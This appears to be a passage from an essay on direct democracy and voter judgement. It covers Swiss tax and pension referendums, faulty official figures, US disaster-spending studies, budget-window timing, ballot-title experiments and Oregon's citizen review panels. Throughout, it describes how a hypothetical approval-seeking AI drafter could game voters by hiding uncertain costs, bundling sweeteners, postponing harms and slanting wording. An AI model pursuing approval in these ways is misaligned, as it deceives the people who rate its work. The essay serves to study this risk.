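In a survey after the vote, 74 per cent of respondents said they had found it rather hard to understand what the reform was about. About a third of voters followed the rule "if in doubt, vote no", according to Swissinfo's *Voters baffled by company tax reforms*. Benteli and colleagues report that 39 per cent of yes voters and 20 per cent of no voters followed a recommendation from friends, a party or the government. Distrust of business also made a no vote much more likely.

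This default is a useful defence. In the numerical model, voters ignored what they couldn't see. If they instead mark a draft down for every part they don't understand, an obscure clause loses the drafter votes, and a drafter that learns from results would have a reason to write simpler laws.

However, rejecting doubtful proposals protects voters only if they notice that information is missing. In 2017 the difficulty was obvious to anyone who opened the booklet. In 2008 the precise figures hid the missing information, so a voter who rejected everything doubtful might have seen nothing to doubt. A drafter could therefore get around this habit by making a law seem clear without clarifying its consequences.

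Voters who default to no reject good proposals along with bad ones. In 2017, majorities of both yes and no voters accepted that a reform was necessary and useful, but the no vote left Switzerland with tax privileges it had promised to abolish and at risk of European sanctions.

### Pension money for company tax cuts

The government began again with the canton of Vaud as its model, because voters there had accepted lower company taxes together with higher child allowances and other social spending. It proposed raising the minimum child allowance by 30 francs a month nationwide, but almost nobody liked the idea.

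In May 2018 a committee of the upper house replaced the child allowances with money for the state pension. The pension fund would receive one franc for every franc the tax reform would cost, about 2 billion francs a year. About 1.2 billion francs of this would come from higher payroll contributions, which employers and employees shared equally. The rest would come from value-added tax and the federal budget. On 19 May 2019 the combined law won 66.4 per cent of the vote and a majority in every canton.

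Critics called it a *Kuhhandel*, literally a cow trade, the German term for political horse-trading. The pension money had nothing to do with company tax, and people who wanted only one of the two couldn't vote for it alone. Jürg Grossen, a Green Liberal member of parliament, said that linking unrelated subjects came close to coercing the voters. Parliament could have split the law into two parts, each open to its own referendum, with neither taking effect unless both survived, but the lower house rejected this by 101 votes to 93.

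Supporters also had a serious case. They took the 2017 rejection as a sign that citizens wanted something in return for tax cuts, and they tried to provide it. Christian Levrat, president of the Social Democrats, argued that the pension part redistributed money to lower earners, because high earners paid contributions on their whole salary without getting correspondingly higher pensions. Neither the left nor the business parties would have supported the other's half alone. A committee of the lower house argued that a single vote was more transparent because people could judge the reform as a whole.

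The tax part had changed too. Parliament had dropped the deduction for unpaid interest everywhere except, in effect, in Zurich, and had raised the tax on dividends. It had also restricted the 2008 provision so that companies listed in Switzerland could return capital tax-free only if they paid out at least as much in taxable dividends. Parliament exempted capital that companies had brought with them when they moved to Switzerland after the 2008 vote. So some of the gain in support may reflect a better tax law.

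A survey after the vote asked people how they would have voted on the two parts separately. The answers, from Benteli and colleagues, were:

| Choice if the parts had been separate | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Yes to both | 42% |
| Yes to pensions only | 29% |
| Yes to company tax only | 7% |
| No to both | 7% |

The pension part would have had 71 per cent support and the tax part 49 per cent. Another 15 per cent fall outside these categories. Among the rest, 58 per cent would have accepted the tax part, so it might well have passed alone, though people's recollections after a clear victory are not very reliable evidence. Adding the pension part clearly brought in the 29 per cent who, for the sake of pensions, accepted a tax reform they would otherwise have rejected.

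The pension money can be seen as a compromise or a sweetener, depending on whether one judges the whole law or only the tax reform. It is a visible merit of the whole law, since it really does go to pensioners, but it worked like framing for the tax reform because it moved votes without making that reform any better or worse. Both descriptions are accurate, and I don't think the survey can settle which one to use. A fair test would be whether the people who accepted the trade understood what it would cost them, including the higher payroll contributions. These fall mostly on the young, because a 25-year-old would pay them for forty years and a 55-year-old for ten.

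A drafter rewarded for yes votes may find it much easier to attach something popular to a contested measure than to persuade people that the measure is good, and can do so without hiding anything.

### Two other votes with wrong figures

Official figures misled Swiss voters in February 2016, as they had in the company tax vote of 2008. The 2016 vote was on a popular initiative, a proposal put forward by citizens, to end a tax disadvantage for married couples. The government told voters that the disadvantage affected about 80,000 two-income couples. In June 2018 it admitted that it had left out couples with children and that the right number was about 454,000, as the voting database Swissvotes recounts. The initiative had failed with 50.8 per cent against it, according to JURIST's *Switzerland Supreme Court overturns nationwide referendum on income tax*.

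In April 2019 the Federal Court annulled the result, the first time it had done so for a federal vote. The initiative had failed, so nobody could have relied on a new law, which partly explains why the court ruled differently than it had on the company tax vote. The campaigners withdrew the initiative in early 2020, and the repeat vote never took place.

The third case concerned a pension reform that raised women's retirement age from 64 to 65 and passed with 50.6 per cent of the vote in September 2022. In August 2024 the social insurance office announced that it had overestimated future pension spending, which had made the reform look more urgent than it was. The Federal Court upheld the vote that December. In Bundesgericht's *151 I 225* (2024), the judges left open how serious the error was, but held that it was too small to justify annulment and that annulment would conflict with legal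 certainty. Along with the reform, voters had accepted an increase in value-added tax, which shops had been charging since January. According to blue News' *Federal Court declares higher retirement age for women valid* (2024), the tax increase would have lost its legal basis without the higher retirement age, and nobody could have refunded it.

### Optimistic errors without deceit

None of this shows that anyone meant to deceive the voters. The Federal Court wrote in 2011 that the booklet suppressed important facts, but it was judging what voters had been told and made no finding about motives. In the pension case, according to Töny (2024), an outside inquiry found that the forecasting model lacked methodological depth but cleared the office of carelessness.

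In all three cases, though, the error helped the side that narrowly won. This can happen even if officials make mistakes in both directions equally often. Suppose that if voters had the right figures, 100 bills would get 49 per cent of the vote and another 100 would get 51. Honest mistakes in the booklet add two points to a bill's support as often as they take two away. The bills that gain two points finish at 51 or 53 per cent and pass, while those that lose two finish at 47 or 49 and fail. All 100 successful bills then owe part of their support to an error in their favour. If the bills would instead have got 70 per cent, mistakes of this size would change no results, and half of the successful bills would have had an error against them.

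Forecast errors are also easier to discover when a law passes, which adds to the effect. People can then compare the law's actual costs with the forecast. If a bill fails because the forecast was too pessimistic, nobody sees the revenue it would have raised. The marriage-tax error came to light even though the initiative failed, because the error concerned couples who were already paying the tax.

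The 2008 mistake also favoured the proposal. When officials leave out a cost because they can't estimate it, readers in effect count it as zero, so the omission always makes the proposal look cheaper, however honest the officials are. An AI drafter that kept whatever wording won votes could easily do the same, giving exact figures for the small costs and leaving out the large uncertain one.

*Behördenkommunikation vor Abstimmungen* (2023), a parliamentary review by the Geschäftsprüfungskommission des Nationalrates, gives the best indication of how common such faults are. It examined official information before four votes and found that the information mostly met the legal standards, with isolated faults in each case. The booklet for a vote on film funding, for example, included an oversimplified chart that left voters without the correct information. Before a vote on the liability of multinational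 companies, a minister publicly gave a figure for the number of companies affected, although the booklet had explained that no such figure was possible.

The committee had picked these four votes because the media had criticised the official information. The mild findings are therefore reassuring, since even these disputed cases revealed nothing on the scale of 2008. But four votes are too few to show how often such errors occur, and the reviewers checked official statements against legal principles rather than comparing forecasts with results years later. Such a review could miss an error like the one in the pension model.

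They did find a weakness in how the government checks its figures. The ministry responsible for a proposal supplies the booklet's content. A second person is supposed to check it but did not always have the necessary expertise, and some errors got through. Ministries also made little use of the binding drafting instructions because they assumed the Federal Chancellery, which edits the booklet, would catch any problems. Voters of all ages and political views rely heavily on the booklet and trust it, even though many find it hard to read.

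## Disaster spending and laws whose costs arrive after the vote

Swiss voters in 2008 had no figure for the main cost of the law they approved. Voters can also misjudge a policy because its effects come years later, and US disaster spending offers a way to measure this. A government can pay for levees before a flood, or for repairs and cash grants after it. The levees often save more money than they cost, but nobody sees the flood damage they prevented.

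Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, matched federal disaster spending with presidential election results in nearly all of the 3,141 US counties. For each election from 1988 to 2004, they totaled federal spending in each county over the previous three years on relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and on preparedness, such as flood control works. They estimated how each kind of spending changed the vote for the president's party by comparing each county with itself over time and allowing for nationwide swings.

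When disaster relief spending in a county rose from 1 dollar per person to 10, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. Spending on disaster preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote.

Preparedness spending did reduce damage. A 1 per cent rise in this spending over two election cycles was associated with a fall of about 0.105 per cent in damage in the next cycle. Damage averaged 47 billion dollars a cycle and preparedness spending totalled 670 million over two cycles, so an extra 6.7 million prevented about 49 million in damage, or 7.37 dollars for each dollar spent. Levees last longer than one cycle, so Healy and Malhotra put the full value of each dollar spent at about 15 dollars, after allowing for interest and wear.

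That figure is rough, since the standard error of the damage estimate, taken at face value, allows anything from about 3 dollars to 27. The figure is also an average over projects the government chose to fund, and the next project would probably have returned less. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) cites a later US Chamber of Commerce estimate of 13 dollars. Preparedness was a good investment even at the bottom of the range, yet the federal government spent about 3 billion dollars a year on relief and 195 million on preparedness.

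### Two votes for 600,000 dollars

Suppose an approval-seeking drafter could divide a county's disaster budget. In the three years before the 2000 election, the national averages were $34.50 per person for relief and $1.59 for preparedness. At those rates, a county with 25,000 residents and 10,000 voters would have had about $40,000 for preparedness. Healy and Malhotra's estimates imply that the drafter would gain the most approval by moving all of it to relief, which would win about two votes and lead to roughly $600,000 of extra damage in later years.

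Residents would receive the 40,000 dollars as relief, but the trade is terrible for them. As Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem predicts, the drafter gives up the levees entirely because its reward includes no penalty for doing so. It gains very little reward in return. By the same arithmetic, a government would lose almost no votes by adopting a rule that protects the preparedness budget.

Actual governments moved some way in this direction. Excluding grants to fire departments, federal preparedness spending fell from 28 cents per dollar of relief before the 1988 election to 1 cent before the 2004 election. Including those grants, the 2004 figure is 5 cents. Electoral incentives may explain part of the fall, but the government also shifted its attention to terrorism after September 2001.

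### Whether voters dislike prevention or fail to notice it

Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations for the pattern. Voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals, but not collective relief such as clearing debris. This might explain why they ignored preparedness, which nearly always consists of public works. Large projects and projects that began and ended within one presidency did no better with voters than other projects. Spending in the last year before an election did not win noticeably more votes than spending over the whole three years. So the voters in this study were "myopic" in the sense that they rewarded help after a disaster and ignored protection before it.

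Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, object that voters may support prevention even if they don't reward it at elections. They surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and found that 69 per cent would put prevention ahead of relief, while 20 per cent would put relief first. Respondents also rated an imaginary governor seeking re-election, who in some versions had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on disasters. Spending more on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. Most respondents also put prevention first in a second survey in 2023, when Covid was less on people's minds.

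Both sets of results can be right. The survey told people what the governor had done, but a real voter may never learn that a culvert has been widened. Relief follows an event that everyone has heard about. Gilens and colleagues accept that their result applies when voters can see both kinds of spending equally well.

They also looked at state ballot measures on disaster preparedness between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved nine of the eleven that legislatures had put on general election ballots (82 per cent), compared with 75 per cent of such referendums on all subjects. At the usual rate, about eight would have passed, which suggests that prevention does no worse than other subjects. Supporters may also have timed the measures well. California's 4.1 billion dollar flood bond passed with 64 per cent in 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, and the ballot argument for it mentioned Katrina.

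These referendums resemble citizen review more closely than presidential elections do, because people voted on the measure itself. A drafter seeking approval might well write a good flood bill if asked for one separately. If asked for an annual budget with hundreds of items, it would have a reason to cut flood protection and spend the money on something voters would notice. The same citizens could approve both drafts without changing their minds about floods.

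Later studies of elections have given mixed results. Morvan and Paty (2024), in *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, found that natural disasters reduced the chances of French mayors who sought re-election between 2008 and 2020. Prevention plans limited the financial damage to their municipalities, but voters did not reward the mayors for them. In Mexico City, however, Calacino and Martinez-Alvarez (2025) found in *Voters Can Reward Climate Adaptation Policy* that neighbourhoods where a programme helped households cope with water shortages gave more support to the party behind it. The programme seems to have reduced people's dependence on poor water sources, so they may have felt its benefit before the next drought.

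Something similar may have happened with Project Impact, a US programme of the late 1990s that gave 57 communities grants for disaster preparation and involved local businesses and leaders. Healy and Malhotra found that the Democratic vote held up 1.9 per cent better in those communities than elsewhere between 1996 and 2000. They call this only suggestive, since the chosen communities may have differed in other ways. If visibility explains this result, a drafter could make protection popular by showing people what it does, which would be a harmless way to seek approval.

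Voters could also have a good reason to distrust prevention spending. Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, model elections in which voters do not know politicians' motives. A politician who orders expensive sea walls might want to protect the town or to enrich a contractor. In the model, fully rational voters re-elect incumbents who they know spend too little on prevention, and would punish any who spent more. Better information about floods would not be enough to change this, because voters would still doubt the politician's motives.

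### Impatience or doubt

People might discount a distant benefit because they would rather have it now, or because they doubt it will arrive. Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews tried to separate these reasons in a 2008 survey experiment on Social Security, the US public pension programme, published as *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012). Respondents read that the programme would eventually run short of money, forcing large tax rises and benefit cuts, and that a reform could prevent this with smaller tax rises and cuts that began at once. Some read that the shortage was 5 years away, and others read that it was 40 years away.

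Jacobs and Matthews (2013), in *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier*, found that support for the reform was nearly 20 per cent higher when the benefit was 5 years away rather than 40. The date mattered to respondents with little trust in government, but those with more trust were about as willing to pay for the later benefit as for the earlier one. The date also mattered less to people who were also told that the reform needed only simple bookkeeping and would give the government no trouble. Jacobs and Matthews found little sign that people rejected the later benefit out of impatience or because they expected to be dead by then.

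Interest can't easily explain the result. It would lead a cautious investor to want a much larger payment after 40 years than after 5, but trusting respondents can calculate interest as well as distrustful ones.

The evidence for doubt is weaker on another point. In *Does Timing Matter?*, an earlier paper on the first 1,067 respondents, Jacobs and Matthews report that their reassuring text raised people's average estimate of how likely the reform was to work by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Much of the case therefore depends on the difference between trusting and distrustful people. The experimenters could not assign trust at random, so the two groups may also differ in other ways.

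Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, found a larger role for patience. They asked 2,618 Americans to divide 100 million dollars between preparedness and relief. The median allocation to preparedness was 48 million, and people who described themselves as patient allocated about 2 million more to it than impatient people did. Experience of a disaster made no consistent difference. But according to *Measuring Time Preferences in Large Surveys*, standard survey questions tend to confuse attitudes to delay with attitudes to risk, so some of the apparent impatience may be wariness of risk.

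Information had a bigger effect than patience in Bechtel and Mannino's survey. People in one group read that more investment beforehand could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. They gave about $5 million more to preparedness than people who had read nothing about costs.

If voters are merely impatient, a drafter can win them over only by moving benefits earlier or costs later, but if they doubt that the benefits will arrive, it can also make the promise more reliable. In follow-up studies, Jacobs and Matthews found that Americans were more willing to pay higher taxes for education or the environment when the law reserved the money for that purpose and a trust fund held it. They were also much more willing to pay a fuel tax for a project overseen by their local government than for one overseen by Congress. *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context* (2017)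 builds on this with a general theory that support for public investment depends on whether institutions make promises credible. A drafter that seeks votes by creating real safeguards will probably improve the policy too.

A drafter can also seek votes with a sentence about bookkeeping, which costs nothing, is much easier to write than a safeguard, and need not be true. If both would win the same number of votes, a drafter rewarded on polling day has no reason to prefer the safeguard. People who rate an AI system's advice before they can act on it are in a similar position to the voters.

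The Social Security experiment also dealt only with delayed benefits. If distrustful voters doubt any prediction about the distant future, they may discount delayed costs as well, which would help a drafter who postpones them. But distrust might instead make them expect higher costs than promised. The experiment can't show which reaction is more common.

### Long-term care and the ten-year budget window

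The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for the US Congress, usually looks ten years ahead and leaves anything later out of its main figure. Suppose an insurance scheme collects 10 billion dollars a year from the start and pays out 12 billion a year from the sixth year on. Over the first ten years, it takes in 100 billion and pays out 60 billion, so it appears to save 40 billion. But it loses 2 billion a year from the sixth year on, and, ignoring interest, its reserves run out at the end of year 30.

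The CLASS programme, a voluntary public insurance plan for long-term care, also delayed its costs. Democrats passed it in March 2010 as part of the Affordable Care Act. Members had to pay premiums for five years before they could claim. CBO expected the programme to reduce the deficit by 70 billion dollars through 2019, about half the saving it expected from the whole health reform, but warned that the programme would begin to add to deficits in the decade after 2029. President Obama had promised that the reform would not increase the deficit, so the ten-year figure mattered a great deal to the reform's chances in Congress.

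Defenders had a sound reason for the five-year wait. Without it, people could wait until they fell ill to join the voluntary scheme, and premiums would rise too high for healthy people. The early premiums would also build a reserve for later claims, as is normal for this kind of insurance. Senator Edward Kennedy had promoted the idea for years before anyone needed its savings for health reform, so the budget figure doesn't explain why the programme existed, though it probably helped keep the programme in the bill.

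As a further safeguard, the law required that the programme be able to pay for itself for 75 years. In October 2011 the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, announced that she could not find a way to meet this requirement. Too few healthy people seemed likely to join, and Medicare's chief actuary had warned of this before the law passed. Congress repealed the programme in January 2013. It had never collected a premium, so the 70 billion dollars of savings never came. The safeguard worked, but only after the ten-year savings figure had helped the law through Congress.

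### The 2025 budget law and the 2026 elections

Republicans passed their large tax and spending law on party lines, and President Trump signed it on 4 July 2025. Its new deductions for tips, overtime pay and people aged 65 or over applied to all of 2025. The IRS did not adjust employers' withholding that year, so many workers received the benefit as a larger refund in early 2026, months before the congressional elections on 3 November. The deductions expire after 2028.

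The main changes to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, came later. States had until 1 January 2027 to require many adults to show 80 hours a month of work, study or community service. More frequent eligibility checks were due at about the same time, and limits on the taxes that states use to help fund Medicaid would begin to tighten in October 2027. CBO estimated that the work requirement would save the federal government 326 billion dollars over ten years, and that the law as a whole would add 3.4 trillion dollars to deficits and leave 10 million more people uninsured in 2034.

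Defenders of the delay pointed out that states needed time to build systems for checking people's hours, and that the health department had until June 2026 to write the detailed rules. The bill's history partly supports them. An early House version would have started the work requirement in 2029, and conservatives who wanted the savings sooner had it moved earlier. That brought the start date closer to the election, but still left it eight weeks after the vote.

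Some unwelcome changes came before the election. Stricter work rules for food aid began in 2025, and the law let extra subsidies for private health insurance expire at the end of that year. But the timetable still put many of the visible gains before the election and most of the Medicaid losses after it, whether or not anyone intended that. A drafter that tried thousands of schedules and kept the most popular one could produce the same pattern without intending to.

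The tax cuts also show how much a budget score depends on the starting point. Many of the 2017 tax cuts were due to expire at the end of 2025, so extending them cost trillions of dollars relative to existing law. Senate Republicans instead compared the bill with a future in which the cuts continued, arguing that keeping a tax rate is not a tax cut. On that basis, the bill appeared to reduce the deficit by several hundred billion dollars.

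### Voters and pre-election deficits

Economists have long suspected governments of spending freely before elections and leaving the bill for afterwards, a pattern called the political budget cycle. Brender and Drazen (2008), in *How Do Budget Deficits and Economic Growth Affect Reelection Prospects?*, tested whether voters reward deficits, using data from 74 democracies between 1960 and 2003. They found no group of countries in which deficits helped a government get re-elected. In developed countries and older democracies, deficits made re-election less likely, whether they came in the election year or over the whole term.

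This is good evidence against the idea that voters accept any benefit now and ignore its later cost. It is less clear that the deficits themselves lose governments votes, since a government that expects to lose may spend more to try to stay in power. Even so, a drafter in an established democracy would be unwise to count on open borrowing to win approval.

But a deficit is a published figure that opponents can quote during the campaign. Most people quoted a figure that left out the losses CBO expected from CLASS after 2029. If voters punish visible deficits, a drafter seeking their approval gains by saving money or by moving costs to a year that the official estimate doesn't cover.

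## Ballot wording in US states and Oregon's citizen panels

A drafter who can't postpone a policy's costs may still be able to choose the words voters read when they decide. In many US states, people vote on citizens' initiatives and on measures the legislature refers to them. The law may run to many pages, but the ballot has room only for a title and a short summary.

### Who writes the title

In California the attorney general, an elected party politician, writes the ballot title and summary. The state's Legislative Analyst adds an estimate of the effect on public finances, and voters receive a guide with the full text and arguments from each side, as Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins explain in *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*. A few states, such as Colorado and Michigan, have a commission write the ballot wording. A legislature that refers a measure to the voters usually writes both the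 measure and its ballot wording.

Virginia's legislature was in that position in April 2026. Its Democratic majority wanted a new map of congressional districts that was expected to turn a 6–5 advantage into 10–1, and the ballot asked voters to adopt new districts "to restore fairness in the upcoming elections". The measure won 51 per cent of the vote, but Virginia's highest court later struck it down because the legislature had bypassed the normal procedure for amending the constitution. Lucas (2026) collects this and similar disputes in *Ballot Language Wars Reshape Major Referendums Before a Single Vote Is Cast*, written for the Daily Signal, a conservative outlet. Most of his examples involve Democrats, but Missouri's Republican secretary of state approved wording that did not mention that a measure would repeal abortion rights voters had approved in 2024, and an appeals court rewrote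 that wording.

Opponents and supporters can both challenge wording in court before the vote, which avoids the difficulty that Swiss judges faced in 2011, when companies had already relied on the law for years. Oregon's Supreme Court changed the title of a proposed initiative in May 2026, according to a notice from the Oregon Elections Division, *Initiative Petition* (2026). In Massachusetts, the attorney general's summary of a popular income tax cut stated that the tax on long-term capital gains would stay the same, but opponents argued that the initiative would cut that too. The state's highest court found the summary significantly misleading and kept the measure off the ballot. Voters don't always see the corrected wording. *Campaigns and the Mitigation of Framing Effects on Voting Behavior* reports that courts changed the wording of two California propositions before the 2010 election,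 but Fresno County failed to make the changes and its residents voted on the old text.

Judges are better at catching false statements than slanted ones. In 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, changed the wording of a ballot measure's title from "establishes additional voter identification and citizenship verification requirements" to "prohibits citizens from voting unless ...". A Sacramento judge sided with Bonta, and the measure's supporters appealed. Both titles describe a requirement to show identification, and it is hard to say which one a neutral person would have written.

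### What a change of title does

In an experiment reported by The Journalist's Resource in *State ballot questions and the power of wording*, Jeff Hastings and Damon Cann of Utah State University asked 828 people to vote on a ban on same-sex marriage, varying only the measure's title. Slightly more than 50 per cent voted yes when the title was "Protect Marriage", compared with about 39 per cent when it was "Eliminate the Right of Same-Sex Couples to Marry". The title had little or no effect on college graduates but a strong effect on people without any college education.

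Few voters changed sides because of the title, which mainly affected whether they voted on the question at all. Suppose 50 people in 100 would vote yes and 45 no, and a new title leads 12 of the supporters to skip the question. The measure then loses 38 to 45, even though no supporter has switched to no. A drafter can therefore gain from a title that bores or confuses the other side.

Craig Burnett, a political scientist at Florida Atlantic University, ran a larger experiment with a co-author. He told Lucas that they chose two subjects, same-sex marriage and public funding of abortion, on which most voters already had firm views and wording should hardly have mattered. He said that simple changes to the text still had significant effects. About 6,100 people across the country took part online in the summer of 2010. Each read one of two descriptions of each measure, chosen at random and based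 on real ballot wording. Some also learned which prominent interest groups supported or opposed the measure.

When respondents saw no endorsements, the choice of description moved enough votes that it could have decided a close election. Adding endorsements removed most of that effect. The respondents had not read long arguments or watched debates, so even basic campaign information seems to weaken a title's influence considerably. However, the survey showed people the endorsements just as they were deciding, and many voters in real elections never see any. Hardly anyone makes up for this by reading the law. In a smaller follow-up with a clearly visible link to the full text directly below the summary, 6 per cent of respondents clicked on it.

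Proposition 8, California's real ban on same-sex marriage, fits this pattern. It appeared on the 2008 ballot as "Eliminates Right of Same-sex Couples to Marry", almost the same words that did so badly in Hastings and Cann's experiment, but it passed with 52.24 per cent of the vote, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 8, Same-Sex Marriage Ban Initiative (2008)*. The experiment's participants were not a sample of California voters, so the difference between the two results doesn't measure the effect of the campaign. But the two sides together spent well over 70 million dollars, and few Californians can have needed the title to know what the measure did.

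A ballot title matters more when nobody is campaigning. In 2016 Californians voted on Proposition 58, which expanded bilingual education. *Politics and the English Language at the Ballot Box* (2016), a commentary in Fox and Hounds Daily, argued that voters were open to persuasion, but that a confusing ballot label meant supporters did not need to persuade them. A drafter with control over the label would have the same reason not to try persuasion. Its best opportunity would be a dull measure that attracts no opposition, and a drafting office produces many of those. The experiments compared only two descriptions at a time, so a drafter that could test thousands might well find a stronger one.

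### Measures that are hard to read

A drafter has a reason to write clearly if voters reject what they don't understand, as many Swiss voters did in 2017. Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins looked for this behavior among people leaving 13 polling places in San Diego in November 2008. The ballot included Proposition 7, which would have required utilities to get half their energy from renewable sources by 2025. The researchers asked people whether they wanted substantially more renewable power even if electricity prices rose, and several minutes later asked how they had voted.

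Of those who wanted more renewable power, 35.7 per cent had voted against Proposition 7, while only 12.5 per cent of the others had voted for it. Burnett and colleagues interpret the difference as a "defensive no", a vote against a complicated proposal by people who like its aim. They acknowledge that the proposition may instead have been a poor way to promote renewable energy, and that some of these voters may have known it. Better-educated and politically knowledgeable people were in fact more likely to vote no.

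Ballotpedia's figures give less support to the idea that obscure wording loses votes. Its managing editor for ballots told Lucas that it had scored the language of 800 measures and found the more complex ones somewhat more likely to pass. Complexity may not be the reason they passed. Measures from legislatures pass about three times in four, and if legislative lawyers use more complex language than petitioners do, that alone would produce the correlation.

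Voters can also leave a question blank, as about 12 per cent of the San Diego voters had done on Proposition 7. Unlike a no vote, a blank doesn't count against a measure, so if obscure wording confuses people into abstaining, it doesn't hurt the measure's chances as long as opponents abstain at least as often as supporters.

### Five insurance measures and one cue

Voters may not need to read the measure or the summary if they know who supports it. In 1988 Californians faced five competing initiatives, mostly about car insurance, with different combinations of discounts for good drivers, no-fault insurance and limits on lawyers' fees. Insurers sponsored some, trial lawyers backed another, and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader backed Proposition 103. The major parties' positions gave voters little guidance. Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, surveyed voters on how much they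 knew about the measures, whether they knew the insurance industry's position, and how they voted.

Poorly informed voters who knew the industry's position voted almost exactly like well-informed voters who also knew it. On Proposition 103, the two groups differed by 0.6 percentage points. Poorly informed voters who did not know the industry's position differed from the well-informed group by 49 points. A driver who wants cheaper cover may not need to understand how a measure regulates premiums if they know that insurers, who have studied it closely, are spending heavily to stop it.

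The blogger jbroad re-analyzed the original data and found a flaw in how Lupia scored knowledge. People earned points for leaving a wrong answer blank, so someone who left every question blank could score 13, when 10 was enough to count as well informed. More than half of plausible random guessers would have scored at least 10. On a scale that adds a point for each correct choice and subtracts one for each wrong choice, the average gap between well-informed voters and poorly informed voters who knew the cue rises from about 1 point to about 6. The gap is about 26 points for poorly informed voters who did not know the cue. The cue's effect is smaller than Lupia reported, but still large.

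Voters found the cue even though the industry, according to jbroad, spent more than 65 million dollars against 2 million from consumer activists, and channelled money through groups that looked friendly to consumers. Proposition 103 still won, and the other four measures failed. The Los Angeles Times wrote in *Head-On Voter Collision Totals Special Interests* that voters chose the measure least identified with a narrow interest.

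These results can't show that the cue caused the votes, since people who know where an industry stands may differ in other ways from people who don't. They also don't show whether the well-informed group voted well. People in that group could say which measure contained which policy, but they could still have been wrong about what the policy would do to their premiums.

Burnett and colleagues tried to test this with Proposition 7 by comparing each person's vote with that person's own stated preference. People who knew that the electricity companies opposed the measure were no more or less likely to vote in line with their preference than people who knew basic facts about it, as Lupia would predict. But neither group did better than people who knew nothing. About three quarters of all voters voted in line with their preference, and knowing the companies' position didn't help the rest. This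 is probably weak evidence, since a single question about renewable energy is a rough test of what someone would want from a complicated law.

### When nobody has read the clause

Earlier theoretical work by Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins gives conditions under which voters can learn from an endorsement. The endorser must know more than the voter, and the voter must have a reason to trust it, such as shared interests, penalties for lying, or a public record of what a group has spent. Lupia (1991) showed in *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes* that without credible cues, perfectly rational voters can choose the option they would like least if they understood it, and wealthy interests can exploit this.

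The insurance measures met the conditions unusually well. Billions in premiums depended on the result, so every side paid people to read the text. Nobody has a comparable reason to study a clause that postpones the replacement of water mains, because the residents it harms will each pay only a few hundred euros, years from now, and many of them haven't moved to the city yet.

Sometimes the people who understand a clause are the ones who gain from it. In the Swiss vote of 2008, the companies that understood the clause on tax-free repayments had no reason to publish what it would be worth to them. Voters who usually agreed with the Social Democrats could follow the party in opposing the reform, but they couldn't learn from its position that the official estimate left out a major cost.

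A drafter that keeps whatever wins approval would gradually learn to prefer policies that harm people who aren't organised to oppose them. It could also trade a clause for an endorsement that voters rely on. If a trusted nurses' union will endorse a health bill in return for one clause on staffing, voters who follow the union will approve the other 200 clauses too, whether or not the union has read them. Those voters would learn very little about the bill from the endorsement, even if it was sincere.

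### How Oregon's panels work

Oregon tried to solve this problem with a group whose only job was to study a measure and report to other voters. In 2000 the political communication scholar John Gastil proposed panels of randomly chosen citizens to review ballot measures. Oregon authorised a trial in 2009 and made the Citizens' Initiative Review permanent in 2011. Gastil has also led much of the research on how well the review works, so the evidence comes largely from people with an interest in the idea. However, the National Science Foundation helped fund the research, and some of the evidence comes from randomised experiments.

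The non-profit Healthy Democracy draws a random sample of registered voters that matches the electorate in age, race, gender, party, education and place of residence. According to Puthenpurayil (2017), in *What is the Citizens Initiative Review Commission?*, members receive roughly the average daily wage in Oregon, plus travel costs and help with childcare. Without this support, the panel would consist mostly of people who could afford a week off. The early panels had 24 members and met for five days. Later ones had about 20 and met for four, which saved money and allowed the sessions to include a weekend.

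Knobloch, Gastil and colleagues (2013) give the panel's timetable in *Evaluation Report on the 2012 Citizens' Initiative Reviews*. On Monday the panel learned about the procedure and the measure. On Tuesday supporters and opponents presented their cases and answered each other. On Wednesday the panel heard witnesses it had called itself, and on Thursday it heard both sides again and began to write. It finished its one-page statement on Friday.

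The rules make it hard for either side to control the page. In 2010, at least 14 of the 24 members had to agree that a key finding was relevant and accurate. Members who supported the measure then wrote the case for it, and members who opposed it wrote the case against. The state printed the result in the official pamphlet that it mails to voters. In Switzerland, by contrast, the government writes the booklet while asking for a yes vote. Evaluators who observed the Oregon panels in person found no obvious factual errors in the 2010 or 2012 statements.

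### The sentencing measure of 2010

The first panel reviewed Measure 73, which raised the minimum sentence for certain repeated sex crimes to 300 months and set a minimum of 90 days in jail for a third drunk-driving offence. In September, between 67 and 73 per cent of voters supported it. The panel opposed it by 21 to 3. *Evidence from Oregon shows that Citizens’ Initiative Reviews can improve voters’ decision-making* (Gastil, 2017) reports that five days of testimony had uncovered possible unintended consequences that even the measure's supporters had not fully considered.

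In an online experiment, reading the statement doubled the number of people who at least leaned against Measure 73. A telephone survey found an equally strong link between reading it and opposing the measure, though people who choose to read such a page may be unusual in other ways. Gastil, Knobloch and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens’ Initiative Review*, describe some of the survey's findings as mixed. The measure passed with 56.9 per cent of the vote.

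According to Gastil and Knobloch (2010), in *Evaluation Report to the Oregon State Legislature*, voters' awareness of the panel remained below half. Gastil puts it at just over 40 per cent, with most of those people saying they had read the panel's statement. Nobody has a definitive figure for readership, but if 30 per cent of voters read the statement and 20 in every 100 readers switched from yes to no, the yes vote would have fallen by 6 points. If everyone had read it and reacted in the same way, the yes vote would have fallen by 20 points and the measure would have failed comfortably.

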